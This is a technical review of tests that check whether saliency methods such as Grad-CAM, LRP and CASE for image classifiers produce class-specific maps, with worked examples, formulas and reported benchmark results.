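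Kibria and Lafond also used a gradient-weighted version, which combines the attention weights with the gradient of the target logit with respect to those weights, so the calculation takes the class into account. They kept plain rollout alongside it for a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, because each photograph contains only one labelled object. That is reasonable for checking whether a model attends to the bird or to the background. But one bird can provide different evidence for two species, such as a beak typical of one and a wing pattern typical of the other, and plain rollout would give both species the same map.

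## Comparing the maps for two classes of the same photograph

How much two maps should differ depends on which two classes they explain. A photograph of a boxer dog contains plenty of evidence for a bull mastiff and none for a teapot. The random-logit test mostly compares classes as unrelated as boxer and teapot. Another test compares the most likely class with the least likely, and a third compares the most likely class with the second most likely. Grad-CAM does well when the comparison is with the least likely class, but on three of four networks it fails when the comparison is with the second most likely.

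### The most and the least likely class

*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* used photographs from two collections of everyday scenes, COCO and PASCAL VOC, and two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. For each photograph, the researchers made one map for the class with the highest score and one for the class with the lowest, and computed the Pearson correlation between them. If a_i and b_i are the values of the two maps at pixel i, and ā and b̄ are their averages, the correlation is

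Σ(a_i − ā)(b_i − b̄) / √(Σ(a_i − ā)² · Σ(b_i − b̄)²).

The correlation is 1 when the two maps are bright and dark in the same places, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is bright exactly where the other is dark. Overall brightness does not affect it. The table gives the averages over both collections and both networks.

| Method | Correlation, most against least likely class |
|---|---|
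| Guided Backpropagation | 0.99 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.516 |
| Gradient | 0.461 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation | 0.226 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.013 |
| Occlusion | −0.099 |
| RISE | −0.239 |

Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation subtracts a map for "not this class" from the map for the class. RISE repeatedly hides random parts of the image and adds up the masks, weighting each by the target class's score on the masked image.

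Guided Backpropagation fails here as it did on random logits. For a photograph in which the network ranked "cat" highest and "bed" lowest, its maps for the two classes were almost identical. The plain gradient's value of 0.461 is harder to interpret. Mahendran and Vedaldi noticed that gradient maps tend to be brightest around the main object whatever the class, and the value may reflect this.

A negative correlation means that the places that raise one class's score tend to lower the other's. In the cat photograph, the maps from the perturbation methods highlighted complementary regions. This is partly because the test uses the least likely class, whose weights give the lowest total on the features the photograph activates, so the main object will usually count against it. If RISE uses probabilities as its scores, they add to the effect because they sum to one. A mask that leaves the cat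 visible then raises the probability of "cat" and lowers the combined probability of the other classes.

Researchers disagree about what the ideal score is. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) ran much the same test in *There and Back Again*, using VGG-16 and rank correlations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. They wanted a score of zero because the least likely class is not in the picture, so its map should be uninformative. Excitation Backpropagation and Guided Backpropagation scored close to 1 at every layer, and the contrastive version of Excitation Backpropagation came closest to 0. Methods that add up signed contributions, a group in which they include Grad-CAM, had negative scores. They attributed this to opposing relationships the network had learned between the two classes.

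For signed maps, a correlation of zero between the maps for two classes seems the wrong ideal. In one photograph, the network ranked the class corgi first and black widow spider last. If the dog's fur lowers the spider's logit, an accurate map for the spider should have negative values on the dog, and its correlation with the corgi's map should be negative.

Huawei's software library MindSpore includes the test and rescales the correlation ρ to (1 − ρ)/2. Identical maps then score 0, uncorrelated maps 0.5 and exactly opposite maps 1. RISE's average becomes 0.62 on this scale, and Grad-CAM's becomes 0.49.

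Rebuffi and colleagues also weakened the correlations for nearly all explanation methods without changing the methods themselves. Before making each map, they adjusted the network's weights by one small training step towards the target class. The maps for the least likely class then looked more random. But each target's map came from a slightly different network, so some of the added difference between the maps for different classes came from the adjustment and not from the original classifier.

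### When one of the two maps is empty

*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* measured the distance between maps instead of their correlation. The paper introduces MIP-IN, a method that fits a function at each layer to reconstruct that layer's activations from the signal coming down from the target logit. The experiment used the same two randomly chosen ImageNet classes for 1,000 images and computed the average L2 distance, √Σ(a_i − b_i)², between the two maps that each method produced on VGG-19.

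MIP-IN, the gradient, a smoothed gradient and LRP had much larger distances than Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet. Deep Taylor Decomposition also had a larger distance than those two, but in the individual images the researchers examined, its distance was above zero only when one class had a negative logit and a map that was zero everywhere, while the other had a positive logit and an ordinary map. In the rest of those images, the maps for the two classes were almost the same and the distance was zero.

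This is what we would expect from the convergence of the z⁺ rule. When a logit is negative, the method evidently has nothing to pass down. Suppose all classes share the pattern (0.6, 0.8), which is multiplied by a logit of 5 for one class and −2 for the other. The maps are then (3, 4) and (0, 0), and the distance between them is 5, although they contain no information about where the evidence for either class lies. The average distance for Deep Taylor Decomposition therefore depends largely on how often the two logits had opposite signs. The researchers rightly concluded that the method was insensitive to the class despite its score.

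A correlation would have exposed the problem, because it is undefined for a constant map. Grad-CAM can also produce empty maps, since its final ReLU sets every value to zero when there is no positive evidence for a class. Testers need to count empty maps separately whenever they make a comparison with an unlikely class.

### The two most likely classes

Williamson and colleagues chose a harder comparison, between the two classes that the network ranked highest. They took the brightest 5% of pixels in each map and computed the share that the two sets had in common. This measure comes from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which defines it for any pair of explanations and treats low agreement as a problem, whereas low agreement is the aim when comparing maps for two classes.

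They sampled 1,000 validation images for each network and kept those it classified correctly. They tested Grad-CAM, four related methods, and their own method, CASE. The related methods differ mainly in how they weight a layer's response grids. Grad-CAM++ uses position-by-position coefficients, LayerCAM uses the positive gradient at each position, Ablation-CAM uses the drop in the score when a grid is removed, and Score-CAM uses the score of the image masked with the grid.

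To turn the overlaps into a verdict, they used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This takes each image's overlap minus 50%, ranks these differences by size, and compares the ranks of the negative differences with those of the positive ones. The null hypothesis is that the median overlap is at least 50%. A method passes if the p-value is below 0.05, which means that overlaps this low would be unlikely if the null hypothesis were true. These are the p-values on ImageNet:

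| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.8734 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0179 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

The five existing methods passed in 10 of 20 cases, and CASE passed in all four. One of the ten passes is doubtful, because Grad-CAM++'s p-value of 0.0179 on ConvNeXt would not be significant after a standard correction for running twenty tests.

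A failure in this table does not prove that a method ignores the class. A p-value of 0.87 means only that the data did not support a median below 50%. The p-values of 1 are more informative because they arise when most overlaps are well above 50%. But a large overlap can be correct if the network recognises both classes by the same features. Williamson and colleagues write that maps for an airplane and a barbell should differ more than maps for a terrier and a poodle, yet they apply the same 50% threshold to every pair.

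Passing doesn't prove much either. With hundreds of images, a method with a median overlap of 48%, just below the threshold, could get a very low p-value, even though two random heatmaps would share only about 5% of their brightest pixels. The overlap also depends mostly on whether the peaks of the two maps coincide. ResNet-50's last layer has 7 × 7 cells for an image of the usual size, so the brightest 5% of the map covers only about two and a half cells.

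The choice of layer changed the results as much as the choice of method. On DenseNet-201, every method passed when Williamson and colleagues made the maps at the network's last convolution. They also retrained this network five times on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, and every method passed each time. When they made the maps at norm5, a normalisation layer just before the final pooling, only Score-CAM and CASE still passed on ImageNet. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and Ablation-CAM all had p-values of 1.

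Their explanation is that the last convolution is sparse and selective. On average, fewer than 20 of its channels (its filters' response grids) were active for a class, compared with about 1,050 at norm5. But in the standard DenseNet-201, that convolution has only 32 channels and norm5 has 1,920. The active share may be more than half at both layers, so sparsity is a weak explanation. A simpler one is that each layer in a DenseNet block adds a few channels to those it received, and the classifier uses all 1,920. Maps made at the last convolution show only what the newest 32 contribute. The two classes may well differ in that small part while sharing most of the evidence in the rest.

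Grad-CAM has a different problem at earlier layers, because it gives every position in a layer the same channel weights. Rebuffi and colleagues point out that if the channels respond to both dogs and cats, as they tend to in those layers, the map can't separate the two. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM's maps for "tiger cat" made sense only at the last convolutional layer.

### How Grad-CAM passes one comparison and fails the other

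Many networks, including ResNet-50, end by averaging each channel's grid and applying a linear classifier to the averages. Selvaraju and colleagues proved that in these networks, Grad-CAM's channel weights equal the classifier's own weights for the class, up to a constant. A photograph's grids are the same for every class, so its maps for two classes can differ only if the classes have different weights on the active channels.

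In a simple example, a photograph of a boxer dog is divided into four cells: head, body, legs and background. Four channels respond to it. A general dog channel has the grid (1, 3, 1, 0), a channel for boxer heads has (2, 0, 0, 0), one for mastiff legs has (0, 0, 1, 0), and one for the background has (0, 0, 0, 2). The classifier's weights on these channels are (2, 1, 0, 0) for boxer, (2, 0, 1, 0) for bull mastiff and (−2, 0, 0, 1) for teapot. Multiplying each grid by its weight for a class and adding the results gives that class's map before the ReLU. For simplicity, each class's logit is the sum of the values in this map.

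| Class | Head | Body | Legs | Background | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxer | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Bull mastiff | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Teapot | −2 | −6 | −2 | 2 | −8 |
| Boxer minus bull mastiff | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Boxer is the most likely class and teapot is the least likely. After the ReLU, the teapot's map is (0, 0, 0, 2), and its correlation with the boxer's map is −0.77. In a larger image, many cells would be zero in both maps, which would pull the correlation towards zero. Adding twelve such cells changes the correlation to −0.11. Grad-CAM therefore passes the test easily.

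The runner-up is the bull mastiff, and the brightest cell in both maps is the body. If a tester compares only the brightest cell, the overlap is 100% and Grad-CAM fails the test. The method is the same in both comparisons. To come second, a class must also give high weights to the features in the photograph, so its map will often resemble the winner's. The least likely class gives those features low or negative weights.

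### Evidence that cancels in the probabilities

The boxer's body contributes 6 to both logits, half of the boxer's total, but it does nothing to favour one breed over the other. In general, adding the same term t to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged:

exp(f_c + t) / Σ_k exp(f_k + t) = e^t exp(f_c) / (e^t Σ_k exp(f_k)) = P_c.

The term t can depend on the input x, as long as it is the same for every class. The gradient of each logit then changes from ∂f_c/∂x to ∂f_c/∂x + ∂t/∂x, so every class's map changes by the same amount. The term cancels in the difference between two logits, (f_a + t) − (f_b + t) = f_a − f_b, so a map of that difference does not change.

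*Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on DeepLIFT, already noted that a unit which contributes equally to all the logits has no effect on the probabilities. It proposed subtracting the average over all classes from each class's weight. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, worked out what happens to the gradient of a probability:

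∂P_c/∂x = P_c (∂f_c/∂x − Σ_k P_k ∂f_k/∂x).

The sum is the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. A term shared by all the logits adds the same amount to both parts of the bracket, so it cancels.

The example shows how much this matters for the overlap test. Each row of the table below corresponds to one change to the classifier, which is the same for all three classes.

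| Change to every class's weights | Boxer map | Bull mastiff map | Brightest cells | Probability of boxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 6, 2, 0) | (2, 6, 3, 0) | Body and body | 73% |
| Add 5 on the background channel | (4, 6, 2, 10) | (2, 6, 3, 10) | Background and background | 73% |
| Subtract 2 on the general dog channel | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | Head and legs | 73% |

The three classifiers would give the same probabilities for every possible photograph, and the map of the difference is (2, 0, −1, 0) in every row. But the overlap of the brightest cells drops from 100% to 0% in the last row. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes how a uniform shift in the weights can distort maps of this type, either by inflating an irrelevant feature or by turning positive evidence into negative evidence.

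Lerma and Lucas made such a change to a real network in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023). They took a trained VGG-19, added up the activations in the top left cell of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. The network's probabilities stayed the same. Grad-CAM's map for "soccer ball" moved from the ball to the top left corner of the photograph, and the map for "maze" highlighted the same corner. When they computed the maps from the probabilities instead, the change did not affect them.

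Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, state the general result for HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM whose maps add up exactly to the logits in networks with a suitable linear classifier. Adding any matrix M to the maps of all the classes leaves the probabilities unchanged. To fix this, they subtract one class's map from another's. If S_ck is the sum of the map for class c minus the map for class k, the probability of c is 1 / Σ_k exp(−S_ck). In the example, the sums for the boxer are 0 against itself, 1 against the mastiff and 20 against the teapot, which gives 73% again. The probability can therefore be calculated from the difference maps, but not from a single logit map.

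These results show what is possible, but they don't show that ordinary networks contain a large term shared by all classes. Lerma and Lucas added theirs by hand, though they think one could also arise unintentionally. Training makes that unlikely in the last layer. The usual loss has the gradient P_c − y_c with respect to each logit, where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent keeps the average of the classes' weights near its small random starting value. Any weight component that the boxer and bull mastiff classes share is therefore probably common to other dog classes, but not to unrelated classes such as teapot.

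### Which rivals to subtract

If related classes share most of the evidence, subtracting the average over all classes should have little effect. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) applies Grad-CAM to the target logit minus the average of the other logits. For the boxer, this gives (4, 6, 1.5, −1). The body is still the brightest cell because the teapot's negative evidence offsets the mastiff's positive evidence.

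Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, saw the same thing in real maps. On photographs of 200 bird species, Grad-CAM's maps for the two most likely species looked very similar, and subtracting the average of the other 199 changed almost nothing. They also tried subtracting only the strongest other class. For the top two classes, this makes the two maps exact negatives of each other, as (2, 0, −1, 0) and (−2, 0, 1, 0) are here. Their correlation is −1 for any network and any photograph where the maps are not empty. They would therefore get a perfect score on a test that compares the top two classes, but only because of the subtraction.

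Wang and Wang propose subtracting all the rivals, each weighted by its probability among the rivals. For gradient methods, this is the same as explaining the target's probability instead of its logit, apart from a constant factor. In one photograph of a black-footed albatross, the network gave the albatross a probability of 0.221 and a northern fulmar 0.731. Removing evidence against a class ought to raise its probability, but when Wang and Wang blurred the areas that ordinary Grad-CAM marked as negative for the albatross, its probability fell to 0.013. When they blurred the areas that the weighted version marked as negative, the albatross's probability rose to 0.835.

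The pattern held across the bird collection. Wang and Wang blurred everything except the areas marked as negative for the second most likely species. This should have lowered that species' average share of the top two classes' combined probability from 0.290. The share rose to 0.418 with ordinary Grad-CAM and fell to 0.137 with the weighted version. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) reimplemented the method with some corrections and reported good results on vision transformers too.

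This is good evidence that the weighted maps identify what separates two classes, but it doesn't make the logit maps wrong. The body does raise the boxer's logit, and someone who wants to know which parts of the photograph count as evidence for a boxer may want it highlighted. Wang and Wang found that logit maps were better at locating the object and probability maps were better at showing the contrast between classes, and they recommend choosing according to the purpose.

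### How CASE removes shared evidence

CASE uses a projection where these methods use a subtraction. For a target class u, it selects the three classes that the network most often confuses with u on held-out images. It computes the gradient γ_u of the target logit with respect to the layer's activations and the average γ̄ of the corresponding gradients for the three rivals. Then it removes the part of γ_u that points along γ̄:

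γ_u^⊥ = γ_u − (⟨γ_u, γ̄⟩ / (‖γ̄‖² + ε)) γ̄.

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The remainder is perpendicular to γ̄, and CASE uses it instead of the gradient to weight the activations before applying a ReLU.

Suppose the bull mastiff is the boxer's only rival in the example. The dot product of their weights is 4 and the squared length of the mastiff's is 5, so CASE subtracts 0.8 times the mastiff's weights from the boxer's. This leaves (0.4, 1, −0.8, 0), and the boxer's map before the ReLU is (2.4, 1.2, −0.4, 0). Swapping the two classes gives (−1.2, 1.2, 1.4, 0) for the mastiff's map. The brightest cell is now the head for the boxer and the legs for the mastiff, so CASE passes the test that Grad-CAM failed.

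The cosine between the two classes' weights is 0.8 before projection and −0.8 after it. This change of sign holds in general. If two gradients u and v have cosine c, and each is projected away from the other, the dot product of the results is −(u · v)(1 − c²), while each length shrinks by a factor of √(1 − c²). The new cosine is therefore exactly −c, so the more similar the original gradients are, the more opposed the projected ones become.

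In the experiments the effect is less exact, because CASE averages three rivals and takes them from the network's overall record of confusions. These rivals may not include the runner-up for a given image, though they often will. CASE therefore removes much of the overlap that the test measures, and would do so even for two classes that the network recognises by the same features. Its four passes show that the projection works as designed, but they are weak evidence that its maps are more accurate. None of the five competing methods is contrastive, so the comparison doesn't show whether the projection improves on a plain difference of logits.

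The difference has one clear advantage over CASE, which suppresses shared evidence without fully removing its influence. If every class gains 5 on the background channel, as in the earlier table, CASE's map for the boxer changes to about (2.07, 0.2, −0.9, 0.33). The credit for the body falls from 1.2 to 0.2, although the network's probabilities do not change.

Williamson and colleagues checked whether the projection ever leaves almost nothing by comparing the lengths of the projected and original gradients for 4,774 maps. The projected gradient was always at least one ten-thousandth as long as the original, which rules out maps made of rounding errors. But a projected gradient only 1% as long as the original would also have passed the check, and rescaling for display would make its map look as strong as any other.

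Changing the number of rivals to one, five or ten had little effect on the overlap. Selecting 10% or 15% of the pixels instead of 5% increased the overlap, but this would also happen with random maps.

### Specific maps and confident predictions

To check that CASE's maps still show what matters to the network, Williamson and colleagues removed the brightest 5% of pixels and measured how far the probability of the correct class fell. A later section covers how such erasure tests can depend on the class. The table gives the average falls. A larger fall means the removed pixels mattered more.

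| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.192 | 0.113 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.187 | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.102 |
| LayerCAM | 0.169 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.154 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.170 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.135 |
| Score-CAM | 0.206 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.147 |
| CASE | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.132 |

On ConvNeXt, CASE did significantly better than Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM. On DenseNet and ResNet, no method differed significantly from CASE, though the falls varied so much between images that small real differences could have gone unnoticed. On VGG, LayerCAM and Score-CAM did significantly better than CASE. The paper's text lists Grad-CAM++ as a third method that did better there, but the paper's figures show the reverse (0.102 against 0.132).

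Williamson and colleagues suggest that the regions which distinguish a class are not always those whose removal lowers confidence the most. In the example, which has only three classes, they are the same region. Hiding the head, CASE's brightest cell, cuts confidence in the boxer to 27%, whereas hiding the body lowers both breeds' scores by 6 and leaves the boxer at 73%.

A real classifier has many more classes. If we add 500 others, each with a logit of 4 that none of the four cells affects, the boxer's probability starts at 65%. Hiding the head now reduces it to about 8%, but hiding the body reduces it to 1.4%, because the body kept both breeds ahead of the other 500 classes. A map that leaves out this shared evidence can show why the network chose boxer over bull mastiff but still omit most of the reason for its confidence.

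## Image grids that contain several known classes

Comparing two maps of one photograph can show that they differ, but not that either is right. A grid of photographs allows a rough check, because each class has its own place in the image. The tester joins pictures of, say, a boxer, a corgi, a teapot and an airplane into one large image, asks for the explanation of "boxer", and measures how much of the credit falls on the boxer's picture. If A_c(p) is the credit that pixel p receives for class c, and [·]⁺ turns negative numbers into zero, the score is

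s_c = Σ_(p in the cell of c) [A_c(p)]⁺ / Σ_(all p) [A_c(p)]⁺.

A perfect map scores 1, and a map that is even across an n × n grid scores 1/n², or 0.25 for four pictures. A class-blind method also averages 0.25, however uneven its map, because its four scores are shares of the same map and add up to 1. For example, if it gives the four cells credit of 4, 3, 2 and 1 whichever class is the target, it scores 0.4 for the boxer, 0.3 for the corgi, 0.2 for the teapot and 0.1 for the airplane. An average clearly above 0.25 over all the classes is therefore evidence that the maps depend on the class. Random maps, which easily pass a test of low similarity, average only 0.25.

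In *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) used 3 × 3 grids of small photographs, each from a different class. They chose the images that the network classified most confidently, because an explanation method cannot locate a class that the network does not recognise. Their new network, the CoDA-Net, computes a new set of weights for each input, so that every logit is an exact sum of pixel contributions. Maps of these contributions scored higher than Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and the other methods they applied to the same network. The scores also rose when they changed a training setting to make the weights align more closely with the input, with little loss of accuracy. The score therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on the explanation method.

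### When the network uses the wrong cell

An ordinary convolutional network processes the whole grid, scores every position for every class, and averages over the positions, so any cell can affect any logit. The test, however, assumes that the evidence for "boxer" lies only in the boxer's cell. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows a grid with different kinds of dog in opposite corners. The network classified each dog correctly on its own, yet the occlusion map for the first dog highlighted both. Occlusion measures the fall in the logit directly, so the network was using the second dog as evidence for the first dog's class. The test would give an accurate explanation a lower score for showing this.

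Their basic setting, GridPG, reduces the problem by building 2 × 2 grids from images of four different classes, each classified by the network with at least 99% confidence. A second setting, DiFull, removes the problem by changing the network. The convolutional layers process each picture separately, and each picture gets its own copy of the final classifier. The logit for "boxer" then depends only on the boxer's cell, so every pixel in the other cells is a null feature for that logit, and any credit it receives is an error. In a less strict setting, DiPart, the convolutional layers still process the whole grid, but each classifier receives only the features at the positions corresponding to its own picture. A little information can pass between cells, but the results were much the same as for DiFull.

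In DiFull and DiPart, the top left and bottom right pictures belong to the same class. The classifier for the top left picture has no access to the bottom right one, so a map that highlights both marks whatever looks like the class, whether or not the network used it.

Rao and colleagues made 2,000 maps per method in each setting, using VGG-11 and ResNet-18. They applied every method at several depths, because Grad-CAM normally explains only the end of a network while gradient methods explain all of it.

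| Method | GridPG, at the input | GridPG, at the last convolutional layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation | Near chance | Slightly concentrated in the right cell | Near perfect |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Near chance | Good, similar to Grad-CAM | Near perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Below chance | Good | Highlights both copies of the class |
| Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM | Below chance | Poor for about half the grids | Highlights both copies of the class |
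| Occlusion | Good for about half the grids | Good | Near perfect |
| RISE | Good for about half the grids | Poor for about half the grids | Noisy |

Much of Grad-CAM's usual advantage over Integrated Gradients disappears when both explain the same layer.

DiFull tests faithfulness more than class sensitivity. Guided Backpropagation passes it even though the target class hardly affects its maps, because no signal can travel back through a missing connection. Grad-CAM fails although its maps depend on the class. It uses one weight per channel for the whole grid, so a channel that responds to boxers adds to the map wherever a boxer appears. A stricter test of class sensitivity on an unmodified network needs tighter control over the evidence in each cell, which patches generated by the network itself can provide.

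A method can score near chance on GridPG even if its maps contain class information. The formula sets negative credit to zero at each pixel, so two neighbouring pixels with credit of 5 and −5 count as 5, although their credit sums to zero. Rao and colleagues blurred the input-level maps of Integrated Gradients, which lets such neighbours cancel. On VGG-11, the blurred maps scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Across grids, the rank correlation between the two methods' scores rose from 0.34 to 0.80. The unblurred maps had therefore contained class information that their scores did not reflect.

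Blurring gradient times input worked on VGG-11 but not on ResNet-18. ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, which recentres the activations around zero and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. Blurring did not help on a VGG-11 with batch normalisation either.

### Why a converging LRP rule scores well

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the study, covering seven networks and adding LRP. The best results at every depth came from a version of LRP that used the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the z⁺ rule in nearly all the convolutional layers. This version can score well even though the z⁺ rule makes the maps for different classes converge. Sixt and colleagues had found that with this kind of combination the upper layers can still brighten or darken whole regions of the map, and the grid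 score measures nothing finer than whole regions.

Experiments with a related rule support the same conclusion. Its parameter γ sets how much extra weight positive contributions get, from none at γ = 0 to the z⁺ rule as γ goes to infinity. Values up to 0.01 gave poor scores, particularly at the input, while higher values gave good ones. Rao and colleagues explain that suppressing negative contributions preserves the sign that each region received at the last layer. A high score at the input may therefore provide little information about the layers in between. They also showed that one can rewrite a network so that its outputs stay the same but LRP gives high credit to pixels with no influence on the logit.

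### How the last layer was trained

In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) varied how a network's final classifier was trained and kept the other layers fixed. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, depends only on the probabilities, so adding the same term to every logit does not change it.

Suppose the map for "boxer" gives the four cells of the first example credit of 6, 3, 1 and 0, for a score of 0.6. If every class gains 4 in every cell, the credit becomes 10, 7, 5 and 4, and the score falls to 0.38. If every class loses 3 instead, only the boxer's cell stays positive and the score rises to 1. The probabilities are identical in all three cases. Gairola and colleagues built two equivalent classifiers of this kind on a real network, and LRP's grid score was 65.7% with one and 11.9% with the other. An even map on a 3 × 3 grid would score 11.1%.

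They then trained classifiers with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With t_c equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the loss is

−Σ_c [t_c log σ(f_c) + (1 − t_c) log(1 − σ(f_c))].

Raising all the logits together now increases the loss for every absent class. The maps for classifiers trained this way were consistently better localised. This held for several kinds of pretraining, for both convolutional networks and transformers, and for a wide range of explanation methods. Replacing the single final layer with two or three layers improved localisation further.

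The hand-built pair doesn't prove that a shared term explains the gap between the two losses, since ordinary training tends not to produce a large shared term. Another likely reason for the gap is that, with 1,000 classes, binary cross-entropy pushes each logit down on about 999 of every 1,000 images. Features of other classes then tend to receive negative credit for the target class, which the grid score doesn't count. Either way, grid scores compare explanation methods fairly only when the network and its final classifier are the same.

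### The Focus score and its relatives

Arias-Duart and colleagues proposed a variant, the Focus score, which uses mosaics with two pictures of the target class and two of other classes. The formula is the same, but an even map now scores 0.5. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) treat positive credit in the target's cells as true positives (tp) and positive credit elsewhere as false positives (fp), which makes the Focus score the same as precision, tp / (tp + fp). They also count negative credit, as true negatives (tn) outside the target's cells and false negatives (fn) inside them. This gives further measures, including sensitivity, tp / (tp + fn), and specificity, tn / (tn + fp).

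Class-blind maps score well on some of these measures. An even map with only positive values has a precision of 0.5 and a specificity of 0, but its sensitivity is a perfect 1 and its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, is 0.67.

Fresz and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on ResNet-50 and VGG-11. One set of mosaics paired tabby cats with sports cars, another paired Bernese mountain dogs with Greater Swiss mountain dogs, and a third drew 10,000 mosaics from all the ImageNet classes. Precision was much lower for the two dog breeds than for cats and cars. The methods may still be behaving correctly, since features in all four cells probably count as evidence for either breed in the network.

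To check whether the measures were reliable, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to calculate how consistently different mosaics ranked the methods. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random rankings. For precision on ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 for cats and cars, 0.71 for all of ImageNet and 0.25 for the dogs. Rankings also changed between networks. LIME had the best average precision on ResNet-50 but the fifth best on VGG-11.

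Sensitivity looked far more reliable than precision. Among the four methods that give negative credit, its alpha on the dog mosaics was 0.98, against 0.24 for precision. Fresz and colleagues count this as an advantage of the added measures, but it may only reflect fixed tendencies of the methods. For example, B-cos networks, another design with built-in maps, give hardly any negative credit, so they will tend to have high sensitivity and low specificity on every mosaic, whatever the class. Rankings that are reliable for this reason provide little information about class sensitivity.

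Fresz and colleagues point out that precision is also flawed, because a method that credited only one pixel, in the right cell, would get a perfect score. Its map would depend on the class but would be useless for explaining which parts of the image the network used.

### Grids of chest X-rays

A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, so a doctor needs a separate explanation map for each. *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals* (Sun, Woerner and colleagues, 2023) presents Attri-Net, a classifier designed for this purpose. For each disease, it generates a map of the changes that would make the X-ray look free of that disease. A logistic regression then predicts whether the disease is present from a coarse version of that map alone.

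Their grids contain explanations instead of input images. They took four X-rays, only one of which showed a given disease, made a separate map for that disease from each X-ray, and joined the four maps. The score is the share of total credit that falls in the disease-positive map. The table gives averages over 200 grids for each of five diseases in three collections of X-rays. CoDA-Nets and Attri-Net produce their own maps, while the other methods explain a ResNet-50. Gifsplanation does so by exaggerating the features of the predicted class.

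| Method | CheXpert | ChestX-ray8 | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attri-Net | 0.488 | 0.616 | 0.551 |
| CoDA-Nets | 0.358 | 0.414 | 0.446 |
| Gifsplanation | 0.275 | 0.582 | 0.440 |
| SHAP | 0.475 | 0.412 | 0.371 |
| LIME | 0.235 | 0.261 | 0.242 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.318 | 0.303 | 0.173 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.143 | 0.157 | 0.193 |

Attri-Net scored highest on all three collections, though SHAP was close behind on CheXpert, as was Gifsplanation on ChestX-ray8. Attri-Net's training directly favours this score, because one term of the loss penalises the total size of each map, twice as heavily for X-rays without the disease.

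The measure that Sun and colleagues call class sensitivity compares a method's maps for one disease across four patients, rather than comparing its maps for different diseases in one patient. Suppose a method marks any abnormality and draws the same map for every disease. If one X-ray shows fluid around the lungs and the other three are healthy, that method scores 1 for fluid. A method that ignores class can therefore score well above 0.25 on this measure, but it could not do so on average in a grid of photographs.

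The example maps are more direct evidence because they show several diseases for the same X-ray. Attri-Net's maps highlighted different parts of the anatomy for each disease, whereas the CoDA-Net's maps looked similar for all five. CoDA-Nets had done well on grids of photographs, but diseases within one chest are harder to tell apart than separate pictures of animals and vehicles.

### A benchmark with only one target class

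A method can also locate objects well without responding to the class. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 explanation methods on eight networks, including recent kinds of transformer, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with exact object outlines. Their first localisation measure, the Pointing Game, counts a hit when the brightest pixel of the map falls inside a rectangle around the object. The rectangles are large and usually central, so a random pixel is a hit 61% of the time.

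Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three of the networks. The researchers then measured the share of the map's credit that lay inside the object's exact outline, for which a random map gets 0.18. Grad-CAM's three perfect scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.60, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any network. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Most of Grad-CAM's apparent lead had come from a measure on which a perfect score was too easy to get. The failures were real, however, as on one transformer with a simplified form of attention, where Grad-CAM scored 0.55 on the first measure and 0.27 on the second.

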